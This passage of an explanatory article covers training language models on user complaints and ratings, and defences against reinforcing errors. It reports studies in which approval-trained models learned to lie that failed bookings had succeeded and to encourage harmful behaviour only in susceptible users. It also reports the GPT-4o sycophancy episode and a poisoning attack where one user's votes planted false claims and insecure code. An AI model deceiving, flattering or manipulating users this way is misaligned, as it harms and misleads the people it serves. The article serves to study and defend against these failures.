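A message that locates the error should improve these rates. Someone who names step 3 has probably read the working, so more of these complaints should be justified, and the model gets help finding the error. Huang and Zhang cite a 2024 paper by Tyen and colleagues, which according to its title found that language models can't find reasoning errors but can correct them given the location. Suppose, hypothetically, that naming the step raised repairs from 6% to 30% and left losses at 30%. The example above would then give 270 helpful pairs against 30 harmful ones, and break-even would fall to 50%. None of these tests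 measured what happens when a user points to a step that is correct, and a false hint may well be more convincing than a bare "that's wrong".

Showing the model its original working may also help. Pressure raised the rate at which Sonnet 4.6 abandoned correct answers by 4 to 6 percentage points when the context contained a full and correct derivation, and by 17 to 32 points when it contained only the final value and conclusion. But when the derivation contained a planted error, the model was also less likely to abandon the wrong answer under the two disputes. The benefit for correct answers was uncertain on new problems.

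Developers can measure all of this before training by sending the same complaint after right and wrong responses to a few hundred questions with known answers. They should use wordings from their own logs and include a neutral request and a fresh attempt for comparison. The two resulting rates give the break-even point for their own rewriting model.

### When users approve of the wrong thing

Praise and ratings can reinforce a bad response without anyone making a factual claim. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with repeated rounds of KTO to please simulated users. In one setting, a booking tool failed and users could not see the failure. They rated the model poorly when it reported the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded.

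In another setting, users described personal problems, and some approved when the model encouraged harmful behaviour. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to recognise them from descriptions of their character and encouraged their harmful behaviour, while giving the others appropriate advice. This model scored no differently from the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, since few of the test questions resemble a conversation with a susceptible user.

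The experiment used older models and invented users, and its conversations contained fairly clear signs of which users were susceptible, so it shows what training on approval can produce but not how often this happens. A milder form of the same behaviour appeared in a real product, the GPT-4o update that OpenAI rolled back in April 2025. The update flattered users, and it also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

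The update combined the reward signal from users' ratings with changes to memory and other parts of training, each of which had looked beneficial alone. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user ratings probably amplified the shift. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), it blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. OpenAI called its assessment an early one and didn't publish a test of each change, so outsiders can't tell how much the ratings contributed. The live trial didn't reveal the problem because it measured users' approval and so couldn't be expected to detect a fault that comes from seeking it.

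According to *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), sycophancy grows when sycophantic responses are more common among the highest-scoring responses than among the model's responses in general. For example, suppose a model goes along with a user's false premise in 20% of its responses, but in 30% of its top-scoring ones. Training that favours high scores will then push the rate above 20%, even if the average user only slightly prefers agreement.

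*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) measured how strong that preference is in three collections of human choices between responses. A model graded how far each response agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid, and its judgements matched human labels about 92% of the time. The table gives the share of comparisons in which the preferred response agreed with the user more than the rejected one did, minus the share in which it agreed less.

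| Collection | Who chose | All claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers playing the user | +10.6% | +3.4% |
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors to an open website | +8.6% | +23.4% |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5% | −2.3% |

The overall preference for agreement is weak, and it is often strongest where the user was right, which counts against the theory that people simply like flattery. But Chatbot Arena visitors, the group most similar to a chat service's users, had by far the strongest preference for agreement with invalid moral claims. Their margin was larger when the stakes were high (16.3%) than when they were low (7.8%). The three collections also differ in their questions and responses, so the choice of judges may explain only part of the gap between them.

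The same paper found that a model's agreement with users can come from its context as well as its weights. Placing a matching user profile directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points across 14 models. Storing users' tastes in profiles keeps them out of a shared model's weights, but the profiles can still lead the model to agree when it shouldn't.

A user can also cause harm on purpose. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) showed that one person with an ordinary account could use prompts and votes to plant false claims, which the trained model then repeated to everyone. The same attack produced insecure code and false financial news, and worked with both KTO and DPO. General benchmark scores barely changed, so a standard regression test would not detect the attack.

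In these experiments, the attacker supplied a much larger share of the data than one person could in a big service. However, Hillel and colleagues cite other work that found the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share. If so, a larger service isn't automatically safer, although developers often assume that everyone else's votes will outweigh one person's.

### Checking answers

When a program can verify the answers, a developer can discard every pair except those where the original is wrong and the rewrite is right. In the example with 1,000 complaints, this removes all 30 reversed pairs and all 846 pairs of wrong answers. Only 54 pairs remain, so the developer needs many more attempts at each question.

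The chemistry study gives some idea of how much verified data can help. Fine-tuning Resonance-8B on its own correct answers raised its accuracy from 31.0% to 38.9%, and DPO on verified pairs raised it to 42.8%. The same two stages did not measurably improve a 27-billion-parameter model, which already answered most of its training questions correctly.

The smaller model mainly became more consistent. Its accuracy on a single attempt rose by about 13 points over these stages, but the share of reactions that it solved at least once in nine attempts rose by only 4 points. Verification can't supply a right answer that the model never produces. A user's hint could, in principle, help the model produce such answers, which is the best reason to keep collecting hints even where a checker exists.

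Wrong answers can be reinforced again if the checker is faulty. Aamir and Bin Adil found that when they searched replies for the correct answer, their estimates of how often their models gave in were 18 and 24 points too low. A reply such as "You're right, it's not Mars, it's Venus" contains the correct answer while abandoning it. In the coat problem, "the price is £75, not £72" would pass the same test. The checker has to read the final answer, and someone should look for impossible results. In an early run, a program read every "INCORRECT" verdict as "CORRECT", because the first word contains the second, so a tiny model appeared to answer every question correctly.

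Checking answers protects against both mistaken users and misapplied hints, but only when the correct answer is known or can be computed. It doesn't stop a model from learning to flatter people when giving advice, because advice has no computable answer. It also doesn't make the model resist false criticism, as the chemistry model's behaviour after DPO shows.

### Discarding doubtful pairs

Without a checker, developers can use a model to flag pairs that look wrong, but they have to decide what that model should read. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five reward models on four sets of questions, using prompts in which the user suggested an answer. When a reward model had originally favoured the right answer, a wrong suggestion from the user made it switch in 12% to 87% of cases, depending on the model and the questions. A false complaint may therefore lead a reward model to approve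 the rewrite, just as it led the rewriting model to produce it.

Leaving the complaint out causes the opposite problem, because LLM judges often overlook real repairs, as Don-Yehiya and colleagues found. A developer can score each pair with and without the complaint and keep it only if the rewrite wins both times. This should remove many reversed pairs, but it will also discard good repairs that only the user could see. Filtering with a reward model greatly improved RLHI's results, but the paper didn't report how many wrong winners the filter removed.

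Developers can also sample several new answers without the complaint and treat the complaint as doubtful if most of them match the criticised response. In the chemistry study, after the DPO stage, the most common answer among nine attempts was right more often than a single attempt (54.0% versus 41.6%), but it was still wrong nearly half the time. This filter would also discard justified complaints about the mistakes the model makes most consistently.

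Filters are less effective when users approve of harmful behaviour. Williams and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini remove problematic conversations before each round of training. This often reduced the harm, but no version of the filter worked best in every task. In the booking task, the model stopped lying that bookings had succeeded and instead learned to talk users out of booking, which the filter didn't catch. In other tasks, the filter removed the obvious cases, but the model learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained.

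Adding ordinary safety examples worked even less well. Even when they made up 75% of the training data, they did little to reduce the harmful behaviour but improved the model's scores on safety tests. A developer who relied on those scores would underestimate the problem.

### Requiring agreement between users

Two users who judge a response independently are less likely to both be mistaken than one user alone, so complaints from both are stronger evidence than a single complaint. Suppose half of the model's responses are wrong, 18% of users complain about a wrong response, and 2% complain about a right one. A single complaint is then justified 90% of the time, as in the earlier example. If two users independently complain about the same response, the odds that it is wrong rise from 9:1 to 81:1, a probability of about 99%. With the same repair and loss rates as before, 1,000 such cases would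 give about 59 helpful pairs and 4 harmful ones, compared with 54 and 30 for single complaints.

This protection would miss most wrong responses, since only about 3% of those shown to two users would draw complaints from both. In practice, two users rarely see the same response, so the developer has to group similar questions and decide whether the complaints concern the same fault. The developer would also lose most feedback on rare subjects.

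Agreement among users doesn't help when the model misapplies a hint. In about 930 of the 1,000 pairs, one wrong answer would still be preferred to another, however many people had found the original fault. Agreement also fails when users share a misconception, as does HELiX's guarantee.

When models are trained on approval, the result depends on who gives it. Comparing Chatbot Arena with Community Alignment suggests that a broader and more deliberately chosen group of people may be less inclined to reward agreement with false claims. This evidence is indirect, because Bhattacharjee and colleagues compared existing datasets and didn't train models on them. They recommend balancing the data by whether the user's claim is valid, so that training doesn't reward agreement most where the model should object.

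A vote among the users who received a response wouldn't have stopped the behaviour in the manipulation experiment, because the model gave its harmful advice only to susceptible users, who approved of it. The developer would have to show the response to people outside that group, with private details removed. Requiring several accounts to agree makes it harder for one person to plant a false claim, unless that person controls several accounts.

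### Iterative label refinement

All these defences try to improve the feedback before the model trains on it. Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025), in *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision*, accept that some feedback will be wrong and change how training uses it. They fine-tuned a model on unreliable demonstrations, mostly written by smaller models, then tried to improve it with comparisons that were also unreliable.

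DPO did little or nothing to improve the fine-tuned model under these conditions, and sometimes made it worse. It worked when the comparisons came from an evaluator that had the right answers. The researchers trace the failure to $\beta$, which controls how far DPO moves the policy from the starting model. When $\beta$ was small, the policy moved far enough to learn the errors in the comparisons, and when it was large, the policy stayed too close to the starting model to unlearn the errors in the demonstrations.

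Their alternative uses the comparisons to edit the training data:

1. Split the demonstrations into two halves and fine-tune a separate model on each.
2. Have each model answer the questions in the half it wasn't trained on, so that it can't simply repeat a memorised mistake.
3. Ask the unreliable judge to compare each new answer with the existing one.
4. Replace the existing answer where the judge prefers the new one, changing at most 15% of the dataset in a round and starting with the most confident choices.
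5. Fine-tune the original base model on the revised dataset, and repeat.

As in ReSpect, training restarts from the base model, so a wrong choice does not carry over in the weights. A later round can also replace the affected example. The dataset becomes more accurate as long as the judge picks the better answer more than half the time. Replacing answers without comparing them first made the models worse.

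Label refinement beat DPO in all four experiments with simulated supervision, which covered school mathematics, database queries and safe responses to instructions. It also did better in a study with people, who had one to two minutes to write each demonstration and at most a minute for each comparison. Label refinement improved the model over both rounds, while DPO with a small $\beta$ improved it quickly and then levelled off. In the second round, participants chose fewer of the model's answers, so the gains may shrink as training continues.

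The condition that the better answer be picked more than half the time is the same as the break-even point for pairs. When 900 of 1,000 complaints are justified, 54 of the 84 pairs with one correct and one wrong answer (64%) favor the correct one. Ye and colleagues' comparisons were also good enough to make their dataset more accurate, yet DPO gained little from comparisons by the same kind of judge, so being above break-even is not enough to make DPO safe.

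Their judges compared two complete answers and didn't write complaints, so the method needs to be adapted somewhat for chat logs. A developer could keep a dataset of responses, use complaints to choose which ones to reconsider, and have a model that hasn't read the complaint propose a replacement. A judge would then compare the replacement with the original. This avoids treating a rewrite as correct just because it obeyed the user, but nobody has yet tested it on real complaints.

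Label refinement can work despite scattered mistakes by users, and an answer based on a misapplied hint may lose the comparison. But it can't correct a bias that most judges share. If they usually prefer the more flattering answer, each round will add more flattery to the dataset.
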